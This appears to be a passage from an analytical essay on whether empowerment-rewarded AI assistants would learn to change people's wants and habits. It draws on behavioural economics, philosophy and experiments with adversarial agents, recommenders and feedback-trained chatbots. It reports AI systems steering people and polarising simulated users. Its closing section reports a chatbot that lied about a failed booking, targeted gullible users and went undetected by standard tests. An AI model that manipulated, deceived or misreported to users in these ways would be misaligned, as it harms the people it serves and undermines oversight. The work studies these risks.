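In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues briefly note that a family with a child has far fewer choices about where to go on vacation, but nobody wants assistants to stop families from having children. They describe this as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment, because pursuing one goal can limit a person's capacity to pursue others.

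An assistant could stop a couple from having a child in two ways. It could obstruct them, for example by failing to book a fertility appointment or losing the adoption papers. It could also change what they want, for example by bringing up the cost of childcare whenever the subject arises, suggesting one more big trip first, or mentioning friends who are glad they waited.

If having a child is one of the eight goals in the example and the assistant makes it impossible, seven goals remain. The person's power then falls from 3 bits to 2.81, and the discounted total is 28.1. If the assistant instead leaves the goal within reach and persuades the couple not to pursue it, the total is 30. The score therefore includes a small penalty for obstruction but none for persuasion, so an assistant that could do either would prefer persuasion.

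Obstruction is also easier to detect than a change in preferences. In the spacecraft game, pilots whose copilot kept hovering still wanted to land, so they could tell something was wrong. A couple who have come to prefer waiting have nothing to complain about and might rate the assistant highly. Whether persuading them is manipulation depends on how the assistant does it.

Waiting can also permanently remove the option of having a child, since fertility declines with age. Losing that one goal in eight lowers the score by 0.19 bits per period, whereas having the child would have lowered it by 2 bits per period. The assistant would therefore still score higher by letting the deadline pass.

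### What keeping options open does to people

An assistant might not have to push very hard, since people already go to some trouble to keep options they don't need. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had 157 people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each player had 100 clicks. A click inside any of the rooms paid 3 cents on average, but players had to discover that the rooms paid the same. Switching rooms used up a click and paid nothing. In half of the conditions, any door that a player ignored shrank with every click and vanished after 15 clicks.

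Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for players whose doors stayed available. They gave up 14% of what they could have earned by staying in one room, compared with 8%. In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely let some players practice first and told others that the rooms paid the same on average. Both groups switched less overall, but vanishing doors had about the same effect on them. Charging 3 cents for each switch didn't remove the effect either.

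The last experiment tested why people did this. Some players could bring back a vanished door at any time for free, so losing a door did not reduce their flexibility. They still switched 10.4 times, closer to the 12.8 of players whose doors vanished permanently than to the 6.1 of players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely conclude that people in this game switched mostly to avoid the unpleasantness of losing an option, and less out of a desire for flexibility. An assistant might therefore make its user hesitate just by mentioning which options are about to expire.

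Later studies reproduced the basic effect and found limits to it. *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009) used nine doors and only 32 people. Participants tended to keep four to six doors available when all the doors paid equally well on average, but only one to three when some were clearly better. *Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014) tested 63 students with slot machines instead of doors and found 8.9 switches when options could disappear and 5.5 when they couldn't. The threat of losing options had its largest effect on students who believed a machine paid less the longer they played it.

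Neth and colleagues argue that keeping alternatives open makes sense when the current option gets worse with use. It makes less sense when an option improves with effort, as many commitments do. Someone who divides their effort among many languages, musical instruments or friendships never gets far with any of them. An empowerment score counts what a person gives up as soon as they commit, but it counts what they gain only if it eventually gives them more power.

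There is also evidence that people are less happy with a choice when they can reverse it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught a photography course to 64 Harvard students. Each student printed two favorite photographs and gave one away. The teacher told some students that they could swap the prints within a few days and told the others that their choice was final. Some students predicted how much they would like their print, while others reported several days later how much they liked it. Students who could swap liked their print less than students who couldn't, although the students who made predictions had expected no difference.

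Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people try to change what they dislike and start finding merit in it only when they can't change it. The photography study was small, with an average of 16 students in each of its four groups, but a second study with art posters had results in the same direction. Gilbert and Ebert also described the second study to other people and asked which version they would rather take part in. Most chose the one that let them change their minds. This matters for designers who hope user approval will keep an assistant in check, because people may welcome advice to keep their options open even if following it leaves them less satisfied.

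The evidence on searching for longer is more mixed. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed 548 graduating students from 11 colleges and universities through their job search. Students who scored high on a scale of "maximizing", the tendency to look for the best option instead of a good enough one, found jobs with starting salaries 20% higher, but they were less satisfied with those jobs and felt worse during the search. The study compared different kinds of people, so it can't show that searching like a maximizer would raise anyone else's salary or make them unhappy. If it does both, a person could reasonably prefer either the higher salary or the peace of mind.

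Having many options overwhelms people only under some conditions. In the best-known experiment on choice overload, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) found that shoppers were much less likely to buy jam after seeing 24 flavors than after seeing 6. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, with large differences between experiments. To explain those differences, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analyzed 99 observations in *Choice Overload*. They found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were trying to make a final choice instead of just browsing, or they were unsure of their preferences. A long list of options therefore does little harm to people who know what they want, but an assistant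 that kept its user undecided would create one of the conditions under which overload is more likely.

### Whether more choice is better

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that more choice often isn't better. Choosing takes time and information. A new option also makes people answerable for turning it down. Once a prenatal test exists, for example, others can blame parents for not using it. Dworkin thought that choice matters because it usually helps people get what they want, and because the capacity to choose is part of what makes someone a person worthy of respect. Neither reason implies that each additional option makes a life better, and someone who gives up seven options to have an eighth has still exercised the capacity to choose.

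Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about wants that adjust to what is possible. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences and objected that they form through a process the person neither controls nor notices. He contrasted them with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their wants, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. He also described the opposite mistake, wanting something because it is out of reach.

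The students who were content with a print they couldn't exchange fit Elster's description of adaptive preferences fairly well, since other students failed to predict the effect. An assistant that encouraged people to keep their options open would interfere with that kind of adaptation. But it would replace it with another, because the person's wants would adjust to whatever raised the assistant's score, again without their control. It would also work against character planning when someone is trying to build a settled character, because someone trying to become a devoted parent or a monk is trying to lose interest in the alternatives.

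Isaiah Berlin's work on freedom also supports counting options regardless of what people want. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin treated freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants to do. He later saw that, by this definition, prisoners could free themselves by ceasing to want to leave. In his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he corrected the mistake by counting all the options open to a person, including those they don't want to take. An assistant scored this way gains nothing by persuading people to want fewer options.

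In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Philip Pettit accepts and extends Berlin's argument that prisoners can't become free by adapting to the locked door. Pettit argues that they can't become free by flattering the guard into unlocking it either, because they still depend on the guard's goodwill. People who entrust their options to a capable assistant are in much the same position if those options stay open only because the assistant is currently disposed to keep them open. Counting their options doesn't reveal this dependence.

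Berlin's argument shows that changing what people want does not make them freer. It gives no reason to keep people from making choices they can't reverse. Berlin thought that freedom was one value among several and that people sometimes have to trade it for others. If an assistant talks a couple out of having a child they wanted, the couple is as free as before by Berlin's measure but does not have the child.

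### People who settle too early

There is still a case for assistants that make people slower to commit. Some people settle for a career or a town before they have seen much else, and others have had so few options that they no longer want any. The economist Amartya Sen used the second point to argue against measuring well-being by satisfaction, since people in lasting deprivation often learn to be content with very little. An assistant that widened wants narrowed in this way would be undoing an adaptive preference.

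Some evidence suggests that people commit too early. In *Discovering One's Talent*, Ofer Malamud (2011) compared graduates from England, where students pick a field before they start university, with graduates from Scotland, where they pick later. The English graduates were more likely to work in an occupation unrelated to their degree, even though switching meant giving up more specialized training. Malamud interprets this to mean that the Scots had more chance to find out what suited them before choosing. Choosing later had option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense, but that value depended on the students learning something and then specializing.

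People may also stay too long in arrangements they already doubt. In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt invited people who were struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, to let a virtual coin toss decide. Across more than 20,000 tosses, those whose coin came up for change were more likely to make one, and they reported being happier six months later than those whose coin came up for staying put. The participants volunteered and rated their own happiness, so the result may not apply to everyone, but it suggests that people are too slow to change. However, they had been putting off a decision, and making it seems to have helped them. An assistant that encouraged them to keep thinking would have prolonged the delay.

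The best version of this defense is therefore a case for trying things out. An assistant could arrange a month in another city or introduce its user to someone in a different line of work, and help the user commit once they knew enough. Elster gives a reason to trust preferences formed this way, which is that a preference based on having tried both alternatives tends to last when circumstances change, while one based on resignation tends to reverse once the other alternative becomes available. Whether to give priority to the person's wishes from before or after the experience remains an open question.

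An assistant rewarded for empowerment would have reason to help a person explore but not to help them commit. Each month the person spends in a new city may open up more places and kinds of work, which raises the assistant's score. Once the person has seen enough and wants to stay in one of those cities for good, waiting has no option value left for them, but the assistant still gains as much as before from another month of looking.

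## When an assistant would learn to change the person

An assistant can stand to gain from a change in someone's habits or wants and still never try to bring it about. It may have no means of changing them, or nothing in its training may have shown that the change pays. An assistant will learn to change a person, other than by accident, only if three conditions hold:

1. Its score depends on what the person does or wants.
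2. Its actions can alter what the person does or wants.
3. Training or planning gives it credit for the alteration, so that actions that change the person count as better than actions that don't.

An assistant that can raise its score by changing the person has an incentive to influence them. Whether it acts on that incentive depends on whether its earlier actions get credit for the higher score, which depends partly on how far ahead the assistant looks.

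The commuter drives to the office on 97% of trips, which scores 0.24 bits a trip. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment could spend one morning taking the commuter on a tour of the gym, the library and the friend's house. The commuter would make no choice that morning, so the trip would score zero. If the commuter then used all four roads equally, each later trip would score 2 bits. An assistant that counts only the current trip would skip the tour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tour would score 18 bits in total, and leaving the habit alone would score 2.4. The tour scores higher at any discount factor above about 0.12.

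Designers have a practical reason to make assistants consider future rewards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* found that, in the block-moving task, ESR did far worse when it considered only the immediate reward than when it used its usual discount factor of 0.9.

Besides looking ahead, the assistant has to train with someone whose habits can change. If it had trained with a simulated commuter whose habits never changed, it would have lost 0.24 bits on every tour and gained nothing later, so it would have learned not to offer any. It might still disrupt a real commuter's habits, but only by chance.

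### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to check for this kind of incentive with a causal influence diagram. The diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for its score and one for every other factor that matters, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns its score from clicks. The user's original opinions shape the system's model of those opinions, and the system uses the model to choose posts. One arrow runs straight from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. There is also a longer route, because posts can change opinions:

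posts → influenced opinions → clicks

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can affect its score through that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. The diagram therefore allows one on users' influenced opinions but not on their original opinions. Users whose original opinions were different might have clicked more, but no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions.

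The formal definition compares two expected scores:

expected score with X as it would be under decision d ≠ expected score

Everything except X is as it would be under the best decision, and if several decisions are best, the inequality has to hold for each of them. In the commuter's case, the best decision is the tour, which leads to 2 bits a trip. If the commuter had taken the tour but kept their old habits, the score would be 0.24 bits. Because the two scores differ, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the habits. Under channel-capacity empowerment, the trip would score 2 bits either way, and any change in habits would be a side effect.

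When commitments are involved, a path runs through the person's wants even under channel capacity:

advice → wants → commitments → later options → score

This path exists under all three empowerment scores if the assistant adds them up over time.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues note that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and requires knowing which things affect which. The method also concerns the best possible decision, which a training program may never find. The condition about credit fills this gap.

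### Published assistants

Empower doesn't meet the conditions, because its training text is fixed in advance. Its users may still pick up habits from it, such as writing more standard code. If designers trained a new version on that more predictable code, the training procedure would select longer suggestions. This loop could change how people program, but training would never reward the assistant for causing the change.

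ESR comes closer to meeting all three conditions. Its score depends on the human policy, and the assistant learns by trial and error alongside a person and gets credit for the later effects of its actions. In the theoretical part of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the person responds to the assistant's policy, and training can be seen as a search for an equilibrium between the two.

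The reported experiments are more limited, using simulated people on the grid and, in Overcooked, a neural network that imitated recorded players. Such a network can react to an onion on the counter but can't form a new habit. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant adapted to its partner. It learned to wait until the partner had put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full.

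An assistant that plans for capability-based power calculates the consequences of its actions from a model, so it doesn't have to discover by experiment that people change. It will try to change whatever the model predicts it can usefully change. Heitzig and Potham work through a case in which a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and the model treats that error rate as fixed. With the person's discount factor at 0.99, the robot's best plan is to ask for confirmation once before it obeys, which works around the error without changing the person. If the model allowed practice to reduce errors, training the person might become the better plan, but the training would be useless if the model was wrong about practice.

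The model can also give the robot a reason to change what people believe. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot commits in advance to a course of action because a person who knows how it will react can plan better. Here the robot influences the person by giving them accurate information. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the general difficulty that the robot's policy affects the reward it is pursuing.

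None of these projects shows an empowerment-trained assistant changing real people's habits or wants. Only two of them, by Du and colleagues and by Ellis and colleagues, tested their assistants with human participants, and neither measured whether the participants' habits or wants changed. The formulas imply incentives to disrupt habits and delay commitments, but these studies don't test whether an assistant would act on those incentives with real people.

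### Agents that learned to steer people

There is much better evidence that trained agents can steer people when designers reward them for it. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first fitted a neural network to records of people playing a simple game, so that it predicted each person's next move from their earlier ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer this artificial player. Finally, they tested the adversary on new human players.

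In one game, players chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, whenever their choice paid. The adversary earned reward each time a player chose a target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could only choose their timing. In another game, players pressed a key for a common signal but not for a rare one, and the adversary chose when the rare signals came. In a ten-round investment game, the player could send money to the adversary, the experimenters tripled it, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of this adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and the other tried to make both sides' earnings equal.

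| Game | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 157 | Players chose the target 70% of the time |
| Common and rare signals | 139 | Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investment, selfish adversary | 209 | The adversary earned more than the fair one or one that repaid at random |
| Investment, fair adversary | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with the selfish adversary or random repayment |

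To see how the adversaries worked, Dezfouli and colleagues ran them against the artificial players. In the game with two squares, the adversary first put rewards on the target square several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary put rewards on the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. In the investment game, the investor's selfish partner repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

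The 70% figure is less precise than it looks because Dezfouli and colleagues compared it with an even split, not with a control group. The signal game did have a comparison group, and its adversary caused about two extra errors in 350 trials. But that adversary had no information about how each player was responding, so even a schedule fixed without feedback had some effect.

*Attractor Inversion* (2026) returned to the games with squares and signals, using much smaller networks that are easier to interpret. According to its analysis, the adversary changed the tendency that players drifted back to when no reward came, as well as influencing their individual choices. Some players were much easier to steer than others, and 36% resisted. Players' behavior beforehand partly predicted how susceptible they would be, with an absolute correlation of 0.60.

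*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) studied cooperation instead of exploitation. Its agents learned to play Overcooked from recordings of people playing with each other. The researchers then tested them with 10 new people, collecting 30 games of 400 time steps for each method and kitchen. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it, but the recorded players had not played for that bonus. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and walk away. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup.

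No recorded player had used this trick. Some had put a plate down after picking it up by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. Training combined these behaviors by assigning a high value to having a plate near the partner, because this could lead to a delivery, and then a high value to putting a plate there.

A second experiment tested longer-lasting influence. Soups made only with tomatoes earned double, and the agent estimated its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. It learned to block the way to the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes, then returned to its own work. Rewards were much higher in the last 100 time steps than in the first 100, but that comparison is weak evidence by itself, since people improve with practice and the first soup takes time to cook. A better test used a scripted partner that always picked up onions,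 whatever the agent did. The agent did no better than simpler agents with this partner, so its advantage with real people probably came from changing what they did.

These results show that fixed training data, which Empower also uses, doesn't rule out influence. Hong and colleagues' training estimated how each action would affect later rewards, including through the partner's response, whereas Empower's training never estimates what a suggestion would lead a programmer to do.

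Neither study tests the empowerment incentive, because neither agent was rewarded for increasing a person's power. In the game with two squares, the agent was instead rewarded for getting the player to favor one square, which makes the player's choices less varied. Someone who picks the target 70% of the time has a choice entropy of 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who picks each square equally often. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment would have reason to move the player back toward an even split. The same training method might well produce an agent that could do this, but Dezfouli and colleagues didn't try it.

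Both studies are also more about behavior than about what people want. The players who chose between squares presumably wanted smiley faces throughout, and the adversary exploited how they searched for them. The games were short, and the reported results don't show whether any influence lasted after they ended. Talking a couple out of having a child would require a deeper and more lasting change.

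### When both sides adapt

A system can meet all three conditions and still do the person good. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, built an interface that learns to translate a person's commands, such as hand gestures, into actions without knowing what the person is trying to do. They call it MIMI, and its score is

I(S; X) + I(X; S′ | S)

where X is the command, S is the situation before it and S′ is the situation after it. The second term is a one-step version of effective empowerment, with commands in place of actions. But many interfaces do equally well on it. If someone scrambled the keys of a keyboard, each key would still produce its own letter, and a typist who pressed the keys in the same way would have just as much influence over the text. The first term is there to favor interfaces that people find intuitive. It rises when people respond to each situation consistently,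 on the assumption that a confusing interface makes their commands erratic.

With this addition, the person who always follows a recorded calendar, and so has zero effective empowerment, could get the full 2 bits on MIMI's score, because their choices fit the situation perfectly. Someone who always gives the same command still gets zero. Reddy and colleagues wanted repetition to score zero because an interface that rewarded only consistency could succeed by frustrating people until they gave up and repeated one command.

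Training starts with a random interface. The person tries to do their tasks with it for 10 rounds, the program calculates the score, and a statistical procedure picks the next interface to try. The person is also learning during these rounds, so the interface helps shape the commands that its score depends on. If people can easily adapt to an interface, that raises its score.

Twelve people used MIMI to control a cursor with a mouse whose movements Reddy and colleagues had distorted. After less than 30 minutes of training, they reached their targets faster than with a random interface, which is a low bar. Reddy and colleagues also checked the score against 540,000 examples of people using keyboards and eye trackers in five kinds of task. Its average rank correlation with actual success was 0.43, but in every kind of task the interface with the highest score also worked best.

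Changing the person can also be an explicit and welcome aim. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes policies that choose what kind of AI help to give people who are deciding between sets of exercises. One objective is to help people learn more about the task.

The participants in the cursor experiment changed how they moved the mouse to reach a target, and they could see whether it worked. In half an hour, the interface had little opportunity to change what they were aiming for. Recommender systems and chatbots may deal with the same person for years, which is long enough for the person's aims to change as well.

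## Assistants that make people more predictable or easier to satisfy

An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment scores higher when its user becomes harder to predict. Most systems that deal with the same people for years have the opposite incentive, because they would score higher if people became easier to predict or please. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, are usually rewarded for clicks, likes or viewing time. Predictive keyboards guess the next word. Companies train chatbots partly on whether people approve of the answers.

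Making people more predictable and increasing their effective empowerment can be exactly opposed goals. A common way to score a predictor is by its surprise, measured in bits as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Even the best predictor's average surprise can't fall below the entropy of the person's choice. For the commuter with the four roads, that entropy is also the effective empowerment score: 0.24 bits a trip with the office habit, and 2 bits when the commuter uses all four roads equally. Any change that raises this score by a bit therefore raises the best predictor's average surprise by the same amount.

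People can be predictable without being easy to please. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable, but a recommender scored on clicks gets no points from them. It scores highest with people who click reliably, while a recommender scored on approval does best with people who like whatever they get.

### Russell's argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of this worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm can do better than show people what they like to click on, because it can also change them until their clicks are more predictable. His argument has six steps:

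1. Social media algorithms maximize clicks.
2. They get more clicks from people whose choices they can predict.
3. People with extreme political views are more predictable.
4. What people see can change their views.
5. The algorithms learn to exploit this, and so push people toward extremes.
6. The result has been serious political damage, including a resurgence of fascism.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) note in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that recommenders' rewards are typically based on clicks or likes, and that Facebook and other platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning, which can credit a recommendation for its later effects. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a randomized experiment in which Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more emotional and hostile political content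 than a chronological feed did. But people did not prefer the political tweets it chose, so the ranking changed what they saw without making them easy to satisfy.

A platform can, almost by definition, get more clicks from a more predictable person, as long as that person reliably clicks on something the platform has. Russell's claim that people with extreme views are more predictable is weaker, because he offered no data for it and someone who only watches chess videos is just as predictable as an extremist.

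Some experimental evidence suggests that what people see can change their views. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

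No one has shown that a real platform's algorithm learned to exploit such effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a fourth co-author write that nobody has yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

The evidence of political damage is also mixed. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, find mixed evidence for all three of the popular ideas in their title. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their polarization didn't measurably change. Three months may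 be too short to undo the effects of years of use, so the experiment doesn't refute Russell, but it does make the strongest version of his claim harder to believe.

### Recommenders that changed simulated users

Since platforms rarely let outsiders experiment on their users, most research on whether an algorithm would learn to change people has used simulations. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the general term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a system causes in its own inputs. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing its readers' interests. It can also cause one by driving away readers who are hard to predict, which raises its accuracy without changing anyone's interests.

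An assistant that counts only its immediate reward should not give up reward now to change people for later gain, just as it would skip the tour that broke the commuter's habit. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this safeguard holds. They had a program play a game against its own previous move, in which defecting always gained half a point now and lost a full point in the next round. A program that counted only its immediate reward should defect, and simple learners did.

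The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Although none of them looked ahead, selection favored learners whose earlier moves had left them well placed. A different learner failed even without this selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. This was apparently because its current move usually matched its last one, so cooperating tended to coincide with good results. A short horizon is therefore a less reliable safeguard than it seems.

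Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Readers became more interested in the topic of whatever article the site put on top, and they became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much that article interested them. The recommender's score depended on how well it predicted clicks. Population-based training made it more accurate but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of reader left. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training increased these changes only for those that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't learn to raise their scores by changing the readers.

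Krueger and colleagues stress that they designed this simulation so that every recommender changes its readers. They found that the choice of training method can speed up this change. The simulated readers never got tired of a topic they saw every day, as real readers may.

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that looks ahead. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions to raise its long-term engagement. They also propose a test to distinguish recommenders that exploit their influence on users from those that merely have it. The test compares what the recommender learned with what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two ever recommend different things in the same situation, the recommender is exploiting its influence.

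In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender offers a user 30 political articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article raises this user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues.

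The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side. It couldn't polarize centrists, so it recommended what they already liked.

The strategy gained surprisingly few extra clicks. A strong-left user who saw only left-wing articles and never changed views would click on 12 of the 30. If the recommender got the user to the 75% limit by halfway, it would collect about 11 clicks in the second half and two or three before that. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the best source, got about as many clicks. This concerns them because training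 repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. With so little to gain, a small penalty could have removed the incentive. Real people might close the app after a run of articles they hate, but the simulated users had to stay for all 30.

This recommender gained mainly because its users clicked more, not because they became more predictable. Whether someone clicks is nearly as uncertain at 75% (0.81 bits) as at 40% (0.97 bits). The simulation by Carroll and colleagues comes closer to Russell's argument because some of its users' possible tastes make them more predictable. It represents tastes and articles as directions on a circle, and a user chooses an article x with probability

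P(x) ∝ (share of x in the list) × exp(β × match)

where the match is higher the closer the article is to the user's taste, and β measures how reliably the user picks what matches. Carroll and colleagues set β to 1 for tastes around 80 degrees and to 4 for tastes around 270 degrees. Suppose a list contains equal numbers of articles that match perfectly (1) and articles that don't match at all (0). A user at 80 degrees would pick a matching article 73% of the time, and a user at 270 degrees would do so 98% of the time.

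Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that maximized long-term engagement with one that considered only the next choice. All users' tastes started near 130 degrees and drifted toward tastes that the users expected the recommender to serve well. The researchers then used three measures to score what users had consumed.

| Tastes used to score what users consumed | Long-term recommender | Short-term recommender |
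|---|---|---|
| The users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.71 |
| Their original tastes | −0.08 | 1.99 |
| The tastes they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.01 |

The long-term recommender concentrated users' tastes in one region, where it could serve them well. Judged by their original tastes, the content was no better than unrelated material. The short-term recommender had a similar but weaker effect on tastes. Penalizing preference shifts during training reduced the damage considerably but also lowered engagement.

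Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that real settings may differ. They also used simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. Their results therefore don't show how many real people could be shifted toward more predictable tastes, or how much persuasion that would take.

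### Predictive text and uniform writing

Studies of language tools provide evidence from real people. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, had 109 people type captions for 12 photographs each. For four of the photographs, the on-screen keyboard always showed three suggested words. For another four it showed none, and for the rest it showed suggestions only when its language model was fairly confident. A word counted as predictable if the model would have suggested it before the writer typed the first letter, even when the writer couldn't see suggestions.

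Captions had an average of 6.69 unpredictable words without suggestions and 5.55 with constant suggestions. The number of predictable words rose only slightly, possibly by chance, so the captions became shorter. Some writers seem to have skipped words they would otherwise have used, particularly color words, and others replaced a specific word such as "hitter" with "man". Yet when Arnold and colleagues asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, participants named the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one without suggestions 20 times.

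The keyboard that showed suggestions only when its confidence was high followed a similar principle to Empower, the coding assistant that completes only predictable text. Captions written with it still had 0.86 fewer unpredictable words than captions written without suggestions, so an assistant that helps only with the predictable parts can still influence the rest. Training could not have rewarded the keyboard for this influence, because it ended before anyone used the keyboard. Arnold and colleagues caution that commercial keyboards may not have effects of this kind or size.

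With large language models, researchers worry more about homogenization, in which different people's writing becomes more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) distinguishes the creativity of a single text from the diversity of texts across people. An assistant can make individual texts more creative while making them less diverse as a group. Doshi and Hauser, for example, found that ideas from a language model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general-purpose assistant may lead many writers toward the same ideas.

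The evidence from published papers is less clear. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 14,262 papers from 44 meetings of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. The prose became denser and harder to read, but the vocabulary became more varied. Phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and were back at their historical level by 2026, even though researchers were using language models. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of them by late 2024.

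*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested whether a program could still identify scientists' native languages from their English. The program's performance fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over the period studied, and the largest drop coincided with the arrival of neural machine translation. The drop after language models arrived was smaller and not statistically significant. Experiments probably find more homogenization than studies of archives do partly because participants usually respond to the same prompt with the same model, while researchers write about different things and revise for months.

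People can also become more alike while each has high effective empowerment, because the score is calculated separately for each person. If an assistant taught a million people to choose equally often among the same four openings for a letter, each person's choice would have 2 bits of entropy, even though they would all write alike.

### Training on approval

A system can also gain by making people easier to satisfy without predicting them better. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth 100. Over three steps, a system that keeps showing them earns a total reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If it maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each step,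 it will convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what models learn when rewarded by a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had ordinary safety training, with other language models simulating the users. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot claimed the booking had gone through.

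Much of this is flattery or deception that doesn't depend on changing people. In two of the settings, though, the chatbot gained by changing what the user did or wanted. Some simulated users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the booking task, it sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to travel to New York in such weather, a small example of an assistant avoiding failure at a request by talking the person out of it. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful behavior out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but discouraged them more.

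In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful answers, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give these users harmful answers and nearly everyone else appropriate ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they acknowledge that the undecided users' reactions were unrealistic. They also found no significant increase in harmful behavior when they trained over as many as ten steps instead of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, but the study still has no example of a model gradually changing someone over a long period.

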